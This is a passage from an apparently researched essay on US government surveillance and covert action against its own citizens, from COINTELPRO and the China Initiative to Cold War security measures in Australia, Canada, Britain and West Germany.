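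Evidence about how scientists responded is harder to interpret. According to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*, the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. The rise began long before the Initiative, and Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories throughout the period. Yang also links the Initiative to a fall in new foreign students, but that fall began in the 2016–17 academic year, two years before the launch.

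The most careful estimate uses the same method as the Hollywood research. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared American researchers who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, before and after the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, began to investigate foreign ties in 2018. The output of those who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when weighted by citations. The decline was largest in fields that had relied most on federal money and on collaboration with China.

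This suggests that the investigations slowed the work of many scientists who were never suspects. It does not separate the effect of the prosecutions from that of the funder's own inquiries, and the pandemic also disrupted work with China from early 2020. The funder's inquiries could do serious harm even when no one was charged. Many scientists lost their jobs after an inquiry, and Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, died by suicide in July 2024 after years under investigation.

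### The end of the Initiative and the pressure to revive it

Matthew Olsen, the new head of the National Security Division, ended the Initiative in a speech on 23 February 2022, published as Olsen (2022), *Countering Nation-State Threats*. After a review lasting several months, he replaced it with a strategy for hostile states in general. WorldECR (2022) quotes his explanation that grouping cases under one label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He did not concede that the department had applied a lower standard. He also changed the procedure, which probably mattered more than dropping the name. Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022) reported that his division in Washington would supervise these cases and help decide whether to treat them as civil matters.

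Members of Congress have tried several times to bring the programme back. As McKenzie (2024) reports in *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative*, the House voted 237 to 180 in September 2024 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Its sponsor, Lance Gooden, argued that the department's review had found no case of bias, and that so many defendants were of Chinese descent because foreign services prefer to recruit their own nationals. Judy Chu, a Democrat from California, called the Initiative "the new McCarthyism". The Senate did not pass the bill.

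A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, instructed the department to restore the programme. More than 80 civil rights groups objected. Lawmakers removed the instruction from the final version, which Congress passed in January 2026, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). The committee's summary of its next bill, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, does not list a revival among its measures against China.

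The government can investigate the same people without a named programme. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends scientists, said that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quotes him describing a large rise in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Fisher sees the people who need a lawyer, so he may overestimate the rise, and there is no public count to check his impression against.

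Some recent cases rest on admitted crimes. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to smuggling bacterial DNA and left the country under a deportation order. The former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. In another case, a grand jury on 1 December charged a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal officers, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026).

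The larger change may be in the kind of law that officials use. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports an argument by Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he considered less visible and more effective. The government has also begun to revoke people's citizenship after a conviction. *‘Lack of moral character’* (Razdan, 2026) describes a couple who lost theirs after stealing trade secrets for China.

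Civil enforcement is gentler because nobody goes to prison, and in 2022 the department had already allowed for handling some China-related cases this way. But the government needs less proof to win a civil case than a criminal one, and it can end a grant or refuse a visa without a jury. Hu and Gang Chen cleared their names because prosecutors had to prove a crime or drop the case.

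## Covert action against citizens: the FBI, the CIA and the Army

Anming Hu and Gang Chen knew that the government was accusing them and could make prosecutors prove it, but the people the FBI secretly worked against between 1956 and 1971 had no such chance. A target could lose a job, a marriage or the trust of friends because of a letter an FBI agent had written under a false name.

### Methods borrowed from counter-espionage

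Counterintelligence means protecting one's own secrets and undermining hostile spies. FBI agents placed informants among a rival's agents, fed the rival's agents false information and made them distrust one another. In August 1956 Hoover approved a programme to do the same to the American Communist Party. The bureau called it COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", and later used the name for four more programmes against domestic groups. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division for most of the 1960s, testified that agents had used these methods on Soviet spies, then used them against domestic targets and "did not differentiate".

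The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study of more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, explains why going from acting against spies to acting against Communist Party members seemed a small step. The bureau had evidence that the party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, and it believed that Moscow was still using the party. Trials of party members had exposed more than 100 FBI informants, so agents wanted other ways to weaken the party. FBI officials also blamed the Supreme Court for making it almost impossible to convict communists of advocating revolution. But the main ruling came in June 1957, ten months after the programme began, so it better explains why the bureau continued the programme than why it started it.

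Agents in a field office usually proposed an action to headquarters, where supervisors approved or rejected it. The field office later reported any results. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions in 15 years. The supervisors considered the harm. One of them said that when he judged an anonymous letter meant to break up a marriage, he would ask how far the break-up would disrupt the group, and then, "is it worth it?" Sullivan could not remember anyone asking whether an action was legal.

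About 28 per cent of the actions were meant to set members of a group, or allied groups, against one another. In Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical student organisation, an informant suggested that one leader was spending the group's money on drugs and that another had embezzled funds elsewhere, and fist fights followed. Agents wrote to an activist's husband claiming that she was unfaithful, and their office reported that the letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of the marriage. They also told the leader of a violent Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers, an armed Black revolutionary party, had "a hit out for you", hoping he would retaliate.

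A similar share of the actions spread propaganda. The FBI secretly supplied a Miami television station with material for a documentary about the Nation of Islam, a Black separatist religious movement. The programme reached an estimated 200,000 people, and the bureau reported that half as many visitors came to the movement's weekly meetings afterwards. Some of the criticism, which concerned how the leaders spent their followers' money, may have been fair, but viewers did not know that it came from the government.

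The San Diego office counted three assaults among its results, including the severe beating of a woman. Agents also falsely labelled group members as police informants, which could get them killed. George Moore, who supervised the programmes against Black and white "hate" groups, was sure that no Black activist had died as a result. Asked whether this was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

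### How the targets widened

When Huston described the drift from "the kid with a bomb" to the picket sign and the bumper sticker, he was talking about a risk, but all three appear in the record of COINTELPRO, whose programmes had increasingly vague targets:

| Programme | Years | Original targets | Others the FBI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1956–71 | Party members | Civil rights leaders; sponsors of a campaign to abolish HUAC |
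| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | A small Trotskyist party | Sponsors of antiwar marches that the party helped to organise |
| "White Hate" | 1964–71 | 17 Ku Klux Klan groups and 9 others | Almost none |
| "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" | 1967–71 | Groups from the Nation of Islam to Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) | The Black Panthers; most Black student groups |
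| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Never defined | Underground newspapers; all of Antioch College in Ohio |

The programme against the Klan came closest to dealing with a violent threat. Klansmen were killing people, and local police often would not act. The FBI had good informants, kept to its list of targets and thought the results excellent, though the head of the COINTELPRO unit admitted that ordinary methods might eventually have worked. This is the best case for covert action in the record, yet it had the weakest connection with a foreign rival. It also involved harm that the results do not show. One paid informant in the Klan had beaten people with blackjacks and chains, and his FBI handler said that "he couldn't be an angel and be a good informant".

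In 1968 the FBI considered action against a student who had carried a sign with a four-letter word to protest against censorship of a student newspaper, and against another student who had defended him in a letter. Officials noted that the New Left did not seem to have inspired the demonstration, but said that it showed disregard for "decency and established morality". One of the FBI's reasons for targeting the Socialist Workers Party was that it was openly "running candidates for public office". The bureau later conceded that the party had committed no crimes.

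The first and largest programme also widened. In March 1960 headquarters told field offices to stop communists infiltrating other organisations, which ranged from the NAACP to a local scout troop. Agents then targeted people they thought were under communist influence, and later people whose only link to the communists was agreeing with them about school integration. When the New York office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters refused to close the case because there was no "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist".

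By that standard, an investigation need never end. The NAACP inquiry, which began in 1941, went on for more than 25 years.

### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The House committee that investigated King's murder in the late 1970s traced the FBI's campaign against him, and the National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination* reproduces its account. The campaign began with the FBI's belief that two of King's advisers were members of the Communist Party. Its informants said that one of them, Stanley Levison, had helped with the party's finances in the early 1950s. In April 1962, the Atlanta office reported that communists had no significant influence on King. Hoover still put him on the bureau's reserve list for a national emergency, and the bureau opened a full investigation later that year.

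In August 1963 Sullivan's analysts concluded that the Communist Party had worked hard to influence Black Americans and had largely failed. Hoover rejected the finding, replying that they had once told him Fidel Castro was not a communist. Sullivan gave in within days, writing after King's "I Have a Dream" speech that "the Director is correct" and describing King as the most dangerous Black leader in the country. The analysts had received no important new evidence. In 1978 agents from the division told the House committee that the original finding had been their professional judgement and still was.

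In October 1963 Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General, approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King's telephones. The FBI did not need the Attorney General's approval for hidden microphones until 1965, and it admitted placing them in King's hotel rooms on 16 occasions, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Agents had orders to listen for contacts with communists, but they recorded almost everything, and collecting material about King's private life soon became a main purpose of the surveillance.

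On 23 December 1963 FBI headquarters staff and Atlanta agents met in Washington and, according to Sullivan's record, discussed "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader" without embarrassing the bureau. Two weeks later Sullivan proposed that the FBI choose a new leader for Black Americans, and Hoover wrote that he was glad Sullivan's division had finally seen the light. During the next year FBI officials told members of Congress and White House staff about King's private life and tried to stop universities from honouring him. After he won the Nobel Peace Prize, they tried to spoil his reception by foreign leaders and American ambassadors.

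King had criticised the FBI for failing to pursue civil rights violations in the South, and in November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was "the most notorious liar" in the country. Soon afterwards the bureau posted King a tape from the hotel microphones with an anonymous letter. The letter gave him 34 days and included the line "There is but one way out for you." King and his advisers understood it as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. Sullivan testified that Hoover had authorised the mailing and that its aim was to break up King's marriage. Sullivan had since fallen out with Hoover, so the House committee did not take his word as proof. Garrow (2019), a historian who has long studied the case, reports that newly released documents show Hoover did authorise it.

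King accepted the prize and continued his work. When he turned against the Vietnam War in 1967, FBI officials proposed giving a friendly reporter questions meant to show how closely his views matched the Communist Party's. Hoover's initial appears under an "OK" on the memo, according to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*. In March 1968 FBI headquarters named King as a possible "messiah" who might abandon non-violence and unite militant Black groups.

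On 28 March 1968 a march that King was leading in Memphis turned violent. That day, FBI officials outlined an editorial that blamed him and warned that Washington would be next. Two days later the *St. Louis Globe-Democrat*, a newspaper with close ties to the bureau, published an editorial with the same argument and nearly the same wording.

James Earl Ray shot King dead on 4 April. The House committee found no evidence that the FBI had any part in the murder, and thought it unlikely that Ray had read the editorial, because he was in Birmingham buying the rifle on the day it appeared. But it condemned the bureau for failing to consider that its campaign might encourage someone to attack King.

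The committee concluded that the campaign had gone on so long only because Hoover hated King, and that national security was "a convenient rationalization". Hoover's hatred explains why he ignored his own analysts. But he needed Kennedy's approval for the wiretaps, and he got it because the FBI had warned Kennedy about communists among King's advisers. An official with a grudge could use a foreign threat to gain powers that his superiors would not otherwise have given him.

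Those superiors did little to check him afterwards. Nicholas Katzenbach, who followed Kennedy as Attorney General, told the Church Committee that the FBI's actions against King were unlawful and that he had not known of them. But the House committee found that Katzenbach had learned of some of the hotel microphones, at least afterwards. Another former Attorney General testified that it would have been politically impossible for him to stop COINTELPRO.

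### Operation CHAOS

The CIA's founding statute barred it from internal security work, but after riots in several cities in the summer of 1967, President Johnson pressed its director, Richard Helms, to find out whether foreign powers were behind the unrest. The agency could not answer that question without studying Americans. In August Helms had a special group, later code-named CHAOS, set up within the agency's counterintelligence staff.

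In *Special Operations Group*, the presidential commission under Nelson Rockefeller considered some domestic collection unavoidable, because nobody could say whether activists had suspicious foreign contacts without knowing who the activists were. But the CIA's analysts, short of time and flooded with FBI reports, put every name they came across into a computer index. The index reached some 300,000 names, nearly all of them American, and the analysts kept separate files on about 7,200 US citizens. They opened a file on Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. They also clipped reviews of a film about sex that the company had produced.

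In November 1967 the CIA reported back to President Johnson that it had found little evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement and no evidence of significant foreign money. In 1968 it told him that radical students were reacting to conditions at home, not to a conspiracy directed from abroad. Helms sent a copy of the 1968 report to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in February 1969 and warned that a section on American students was "not within the charter" of the agency.

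That June, Huston wrote that Nixon wanted a report on communist support for protesters, including any gaps in the government's intelligence, and gave the CIA ten days to produce it. The agency again found very little evidence of foreign funding or training and none of foreign control. Further studies in 1970 and 1971 reached the same conclusion. Neither president accepted it, and each asked what the agency had missed. The CIA responded by adding people and agents in the hope of proving its conclusion, and the CHAOS staff grew to 52.

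From October 1969 CHAOS recruited its own agents. Most were supposed to work abroad, but they needed contacts among American radicals to be convincing, and they reported on those people too. On three occasions CHAOS used agents specifically to spy inside the United States, asking one to get close to the leaders of the 1971 May Day demonstrations in Washington. An agent from a related project became an adviser to a congressional campaign and passed on behind-the-scenes information.

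Within the CIA, one division wanted nothing to do with the operation, and a group of middle managers questioned whether it was proper. A December 1972 memorandum recorded Helms's view that he could not stop it "simply because some members of the organization do not like this activity". By then the Vietnam War and the protests were winding down, and the agency closed CHAOS in March 1974. The commission judged that looking abroad for foreign influence was proper but that some of the operation's domestic work was unlawful.

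### The Army's files and the tax service

The Army had a more practical reason to watch civilians. It had sent troops into cities during riots and expected to do so again, so its commanders wanted to know what they might face. Baskir (1974), in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance*, recalls that the Army's chief lawyer gave Congress this explanation in a letter that satisfied most of the members who had complained. But Army intelligence, whose job was to protect the Army from spies and saboteurs, had interpreted the task as covering anything that "related even remotely" to people active in places where disorder might occur.

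By 1971 the Army had files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. Its agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because a local dissident might be there, and to a priests' conference on birth control. According to a history of the Army's domestic role quoted by Free Government Information, agents also gathered details of people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives.

A former Army intelligence sergeant, John O'Brien, reported that his unit had about 800 targets in Illinois alone, including Stevenson, Mikva and Otto Kerner, a former governor of the state. Johnson had chosen Kerner to lead the national inquiry into the riots, which the Army used to justify its spying.

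The files did not help much with riots either. Joseph Califano, who had handled such crises in Johnson's White House, told the Church Committee that advance intelligence about dissident groups would not have been much use in any of them, and that officials had needed to know the layout of the cities. In New Haven, Connecticut, the authorities moved federal troops close to the city partly because of FBI reports, many of which the local police had already dismissed. The police chief called the reports unevaluated "stories, threats, and rumors".

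The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) exists to collect taxes, so its inquiries had less to do with a foreign rival. Between 1969 and 1973 its staff created intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and started some tax investigations for political reasons. An earlier IRS project, begun under President Kennedy, had at first concentrated on right-wing organisations. In 1968 the FBI obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an IRS investigation, hoping to keep him away from the Democratic convention.

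### What presidents did with the product

The FBI also gave presidents political information about their critics. On 21 May 1940, as German armies were overrunning France, Roosevelt authorised wiretaps on people he described as "suspected of subversive activities". On the same day his press secretary wrote to Hoover about citizens who had sent the White House telegrams opposing the president's defence policy. Roosevelt wanted the FBI to put their names in its files, although they had done no more than write to him. They supported Charles Lindbergh, the aviator who campaigned to keep the country out of the war.

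Truman, also a Democrat, received FBI reports on trade unions' negotiating plans and on what journalists intended to publish. Eisenhower, a Republican, received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's and a Supreme Court justice's social and political contacts with foreign officials. The bureau tapped a congressional aide and a Washington law firm for the Kennedy administration. Johnson asked it to compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party's line, treating opposition to his war as possible evidence of disloyalty. Nixon's wiretaps produced information about another justice.

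These cases differ in seriousness, since some presidents asked for the information while others apparently just accepted what Hoover sent. But even a president who never asked had a reason not to restrain a bureau that supplied such reports.

### The Huston Plan

In June 1970, after months of bombings and campus protests, Nixon asked the heads of the intelligence agencies what was holding them back. Huston coordinated their report. According to the Church Committee, its options included more interception of communications, electronic surveillance, mail opening, break-ins, informants on campuses and military undercover agents, all overseen by a permanent committee of the agencies. Huston recommended most of them, and told Nixon that break-ins were illegal and amounted to burglary. Nixon approved the plan in July.

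Nixon withdrew his approval five days later. Hoover had objected, and Attorney General John Mitchell, who had not known about the plan, supported him. Hoover feared exposure and had ended the FBI's own mail opening and most of its break-ins in 1966, though COINTELPRO was still running.

The CIA continued to open letters after Nixon withdrew his permission. The heads of the FBI and the CIA had signed a report telling him, correctly, that mail opening was illegal and, falsely, that it had ended. Huston testified that nobody had objected to mail opening or burglary on the ground that it was illegal or unconstitutional.

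### The agencies' defence

FBI witnesses told the Church Committee that the public, Congress and presidents had expected the bureau to deal with threats that ordinary law enforcement could not handle. Clarence Kelley, its director from 1973, conceded substantial abuses but argued that a government must sometimes act before people are killed. The FBI attributed 24 bombings to terrorists in 1973, 45 in 1974 and 89 in 1975. Its informants had helped to stop an ambush of police officers and a plot to dynamite two city blocks.

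The claim about foreign direction was much weaker. The FBI knew that most antiwar demonstrators were not under communist control, but its reports played this down and emphasised communist efforts to influence them, which fitted what Johnson already believed. The CIA gave him a different impression. Hoover also told Congress that communist influence on the civil rights movement was "vitally important", although his own analysts had called the Communist Party's efforts an "obvious failure".

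The investigations seldom prevented violence, which would have been a better argument for them. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups it considered subversive. Prosecutors charged none of these people or groups under the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that of the bureau's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3 per cent led to a conviction and about 2 per cent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI complained that the auditors had concentrated on individuals and neglected groups. The auditors replied that they had also examined enough files on organisations to know that the bureau generally gave no warning of planned violence. Most of the advance knowledge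 they found concerned speeches, meetings and demonstrations.

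## How other democracies treated the same rival

The Soviet Union also spied on other democracies, and several of them had evidence of it as good as the Americans'. Australia, Canada, Britain and West Germany, all American allies, and neutral Switzerland kept secret files on their own residents during the Cold War, but how they treated the people in those files varied widely from country to country.

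### Australia: a ban that judges and voters stopped

Soviet telegrams decoded in the Venona project showed that about a dozen Australians had passed information to the Soviet embassy in Canberra. The United States stopped sharing secrets with Australia, and British officials pressed its Labor prime minister, Ben Chifley, to create a proper security service. Chifley founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) in March 1949, according to Horner's *The 'fourth arm' of Australia's defence*, a chapter based on his official history of the agency. From the start, ASIO's charter let it investigate "subversive" people and organisations at home, whether or not anyone abroad directed them.

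Robert Menzies, a conservative, won Australia's December 1949 election after promising to ban the Communist Party. In 1950 Parliament passed the Communist Party Dissolution Act, which dissolved the party, transferred its property to a receiver and made it a crime, punishable by five years in prison, to knowingly carry on as a member. The act also applied to people who had never joined the party, because it defined a communist as anyone who supported the teachings or practices of communism "as expounded by Marx and Lenin". The Governor-General, acting on the cabinet's advice, could "declare" such a person a danger to security. A declared person could not work for the federal government or hold office in a union in a vital industry, such as coal or transport.

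People who objected could go to court, but only to argue that they were not communists. The government had to prove that they were communists only if they gave evidence in person. Otherwise, they had to prove that they were not. No court could examine whether they were dangerous, even though that was the government's reason for declaring them.

The party and several unions sued within hours of the Act becoming law. On 9 March 1951 the High Court, Australia's highest court, struck it down by six votes to one. Gordon's *Communist Party Case* (2021), a speech by a serving justice of the same court, explains the central argument. Australia's constitution lets Parliament make laws on a list of subjects, including defence, and judges decide whether a law falls within one of them. The government argued that this law fell under defence, relying on the Act's long opening statement that communists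 were engaged in sabotage and espionage. The majority held that Parliament could not extend its own powers by asserting the facts on which they depended. One judge, Wilfred Fullagar, gave the example that a power to make laws about lighthouses does not cover whatever the lawmaker believes to be a lighthouse. Another, Owen Dixon, warned in *Australian Communist Party v. The Commonwealth* (High Court of Australia, 1951) that where democratic institutions had been overthrown, it had often been by "those holding the executive power".

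Chief Justice John Latham dissented. According to the Rule of Law Education Centre (2016), he argued that courts had never reviewed the decisions to fight two world wars and were no better placed to decide who the country's enemies were. The American Supreme Court had deferred to the government in much the same way over its treatment of Japanese Americans, and three months after the Australian ruling it upheld prison sentences for the leaders of the American Communist Party. Latham had a point about expertise, but his approach would have let the government outlaw any organisation it called an enemy.

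The majority's protection was also limited, because the judges accepted that the defence power would grow in a major war. They thought Australia was formally at peace, although its troops were already fighting in Korea. They left in place the court's First World War ruling that upheld detention on a minister's say-so.

Menzies then asked the state governments to hand over the power, but Labor governments in New South Wales and Queensland refused. He next put a constitutional amendment to the voters, and polls showed between 70 and 80 per cent in favour. The Labor leader, Bert Evatt, a former High Court judge who had represented two of the unions in the case, campaigned across the country against the amendment, although his party had let the original Act through the Senate. Voters rejected the amendment on 22 September 1951 by 2,370,009 votes (50.56 per cent) to 2,317,927 (49.44 per cent),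 according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *1951*.

An amendment needs a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states, and Menzies won only Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania. He would have met both conditions if about 26,000 No voters in Victoria or South Australia, roughly one in 180 voters nationwide, had voted Yes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how firmly Australians believed in the rights of communists, but it does show that a determined opposition could overturn a very large lead.

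Neither defeat had much effect on ASIO. In the months before the ruling it had prepared papers for "declaring" union officials and organisations, and its director, Charles Spry, told his staff afterwards that these would still be useful for research. In August 1951 ASIO monitored the Communist Party's national congress with agents and listening devices, and Spry suggested that Menzies use some of the information in his referendum speeches. Horner, who is generally sympathetic to ASIO, concludes that its charter did not authorise this kind of help in a political campaign.

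ASIO also drew up lists of people to intern if war came. In December 1950 Spry thought detaining about 750 communists would make the party harmless for a time. His lists for April 1955 held 982 British subjects, a category that then included Australians, and 4,665 foreigners. A list for Papua and New Guinea had about 270 names, more than half of them children's.

Louis's *Pig Iron Bob* published the categories from the archives. The first was the party's leaders, followed by prominent communists in bodies under "strong Communist influence", which in New South Wales included a housewives' association and a theatre league. The government never used the lists, and Spry shortened them from 1957. They needed no Act of Parliament until a war began, so they never came before the judges or the voters. In the 1960s ASIO widened its attention from communists to anyone who actively opposed the Vietnam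 War, and a royal commission did not examine the security services until 1974.

### Canada: detention in secret

Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in September 1945, gave Canada the clearest evidence of espionage that any Western government had at the time. A month after Japan formally surrendered, the cabinet used its wartime emergency powers to issue a secret order letting the Minister of Justice detain and question people suspected of passing secrets. In February 1946 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which then handled security intelligence as well as policing, seized about a dozen suspects and held them in a barracks without access to lawyers. Two Supreme Court judges, sitting as a royal commission, questioned the suspects in private and published conclusions about who was guilty before most of the suspects had stood trial. The courts then convicted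 some, including a member of Parliament, and acquitted others.

The Gouzenko detentions were small, brief and aimed at real spies. The RCMP's next plan, PROFUNC (for the Communist Party's "prominent functionaries"), was much broader. Begun in about 1948, it listed people to arrest in a war or uprising. Active History's *Remember/Resist/Redraw #32* reports that its planners copied the design of Canada's wartime internment camps, and that the RCMP rarely distinguished democratic socialists from Soviet communists. A 1949 RCMP pamphlet, quoted in Canada's History's *Spying Goes to College*, described a convinced communist as "a man possessed" whom no argument could reach, and officers who believed that had little reason to take anyone off a list.

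How many people the plan covered is unclear. *Canada Kept List of Dissidents to Lock Up in Time of Crisis* (Pugliese, 2006) gives a range of 700 to 2,500 detainees, including babies, based on records a historian had obtained. *Internment Camps For 8,435* (Blacklock's Reporter) describes a military plan to hold more than 8,000. The highest figures come from *Canada's Contingency Plan*, in which Engler wrote, after a television investigation in 2010, that the police meant to intern 16,000 suspected communists and 50,000 sympathisers in eight camps. Eight camps could hardly have held 66,000 people, so that total probably includes many whom the police only meant to watch. The numbers also changed over three decades, and the lower ones fit better with the camps the planners had chosen.

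The authorities also seem to have used some of the files to decide whom to arrest in October 1970. That month, the Front de libération du Québec (FLQ), a violent separatist group, kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister. The government then invoked the War Measures Act, and police arrested nearly 500 people. CPC(M-L)'s *PROFUNC*, an account by a small Marxist-Leninist party, cites the former head of Montreal's anti-terrorism squad, who recalled that his own list of FLQ sympathisers had only 60 names. According to the account, the authorities thought this too few and drew on information gathered for PROFUNC. The party is hostile to the police, but its explanation fits the fact that police released most of those arrested without charging them.

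A former RCMP officer on trial over a bombing disclosed that he had taken part in an illegal break-in. Further revelations led the government to appoint the McDonald Commission in 1977. The commission found that officers had opened mail illegally, burned down a barn to prevent a meeting, and secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal party that won power in Quebec in 1976. In 1984, Parliament moved security intelligence from the RCMP to a civilian agency with an outside review committee.

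PROFUNC continued for two years after the commission ended. In 1983 Robert Kaplan, the minister responsible for the RCMP, heard that American border officers were turning away elderly Canadians. He ordered the RCMP to stop whatever was causing it, which ended PROFUNC, though he did not know the plan existed. When television journalists told him about it in 2010, he said he could not believe that it had "any government authorization behind it".

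### Britain: a narrow purge and a long deception

Britain had at least as much reason as the United States to fear spies in government. The spy Klaus Fuchs had worked on its atomic programme, and two diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow in 1951. Yet Britain never banned its Communist Party, and it screened far fewer people. In March 1948 Clement Attlee's Labour government said it would remove communists and fascists from work vital to the state's security, but it did not screen the whole civil service as Truman's order did. Officials who lost such work could put their case to three advisers, though they could not learn who had informed on them. The government preferred to transfer them to other jobs, and it dismissed a few dozen people at most in the early years. In 1952 it added "positive vetting", a fuller background check for people in the most sensitive posts.

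Ministers set these rules without a statute, and the rules did not cover everything the Security Service, MI5, was doing. For decades MI5 vetted applicants and staff at the BBC, the public broadcaster, though most of their jobs had nothing to do with state secrets. Neither the staff nor the public knew until a newspaper exposed the practice in 1985.

In July 1968, after a violent demonstration against the Vietnam War outside the American embassy, London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit later called the Special Demonstration Squad. Its officers took false identities and lived among activists for years. No statute governed this kind of undercover work until 2000. The unit is only a partial example of a security power turned inward, because the police created it for domestic use and were mainly concerned with public order. But it passed its reports to MI5, which was looking for subversion.

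Activists unmasked an undercover officer in 2010, and further disclosures led to a public inquiry, which started work in 2015. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 interim report* (2023) covers the years 1968 to 1982. Sir John Mitting, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the unit should have closed in the 1970s and that only three of the groups it infiltrated had been legitimate targets. Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means*, by barristers who act in the inquiry, compares those three with a total of more than 1,000 groups. The Morning Star, a socialist newspaper, gives 1,000 as the total for the unit's whole 40 years and refers to hundreds up to 1982, which is probably the fairer comparison because the report stops there. Mitting declined to say whether a conservative state had used the unit to suppress radical change, because his evidence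 was too limited. He also gave the government a separate report that the public cannot read.

The 2026 hearings covered later deployments. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Reports* (2026) recounts the evidence of Donna McLean, who lived for two years with a man she did not know was a police officer infiltrating socialist and antifascist groups. This was between 2003 and 2005, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

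The inquiry may not finish its planned work. On 16 July 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, opened a consultation on the inquiry's future. According to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026), Mitting retires in 2027 and nobody has been appointed to chair the remaining stages, which should examine the law that still governs undercover policing and recommend changes. The campaigners represent people who want the inquiry to continue, and the government could reasonably point to its cost and the eleven years it has already taken. But if it ended now, it would not make those recommendations.

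### West Germany: bans, trials and the "radicals" decree

West Germany faced the rival most directly. Communist East Germany lay across a fortified border, ran thousands of agents in the West and supported the West German Communist Party. West Germans also remembered that the Nazis had used elections to destroy the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy until 1933. The 1949 constitution therefore allowed the Federal Constitutional Court, and no other body, to ban parties that sought to abolish the democratic order.

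The West German government asked for a ban on the Communist Party in 1951, and the Constitutional Court granted it in August 1956, when the party had only about 2 per cent of the vote. Historians estimate that between 1951 and 1968 prosecutors investigated well over 100,000 people for communist activity and courts convicted several thousand. Australian judges had blocked a ban on their country's Communist Party. The outcomes differed mainly because the German constitution expressly provided for banning parties and the Australian one did not. In 1968 the West German government softened the criminal law and tolerated a new party that communists founded that year, the DKP.

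Four years later the authorities found another way to act against its members. On 28 January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed on common rules for public employment, printed in German History in Documents and Images as *Der deutsche Staat erklärt Radikale für ungeeignet für den öffentlichen Dienst*. Existing law already required civil servants to uphold the democratic order, and the new rules treated membership of an organisation hostile to the constitution as grounds for doubting that they would. Public employers began routinely asking the domestic intelligence service about applicants. Teachers, railway workers and postal workers were often civil servants, so the checks reached far beyond jobs with access to secrets.

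A paper from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, repeats the figures that the government gave the International Labour Organization, which had condemned the practice in 1987: 11,000 formal proceedings, 2,200 disciplinary cases, 1,250 refusals and 265 dismissals. According to the paper, many more cases probably went unrecorded. It also cites the political scientist Gerard Braunthal's estimate that the intelligence services screened about 3.5 million people, though this may be an upper limit that counts enquiries rather than individuals. If the estimate is right, about one check in 2,300 ended in a recorded refusal or dismissal, a little below the dismissal rate in the American programmes.

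The checks did not stop Günter Guillaume, the East German spy who did Brandt the most harm. He joined Brandt's party, passed a security check and became one of the chancellor's aides. His arrest in 1974 led to Brandt's resignation. Like the American loyalty boards, the German authorities looked for open sympathisers, and a trained agent had good reason to avoid looking like one.

The Federal Constitutional Court approved the system on 22 May 1975. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under a treaty that most European states have signed, found no violation in a public-service case, *Kosiek v. Germany* (1986). But in *Vogt v. Germany* (1995) it ruled for Dorothea Vogt, a schoolteacher and DKP member whom the state of Lower Saxony had dismissed even though nobody complained about her teaching. The court held by ten votes to nine that her dismissal violated her freedom of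 expression. The majority accepted that Germany's history gave it reason to demand loyalty from civil servants, but thought that dismissing her was disproportionate when her party was legal and she had not tried to indoctrinate her pupils.

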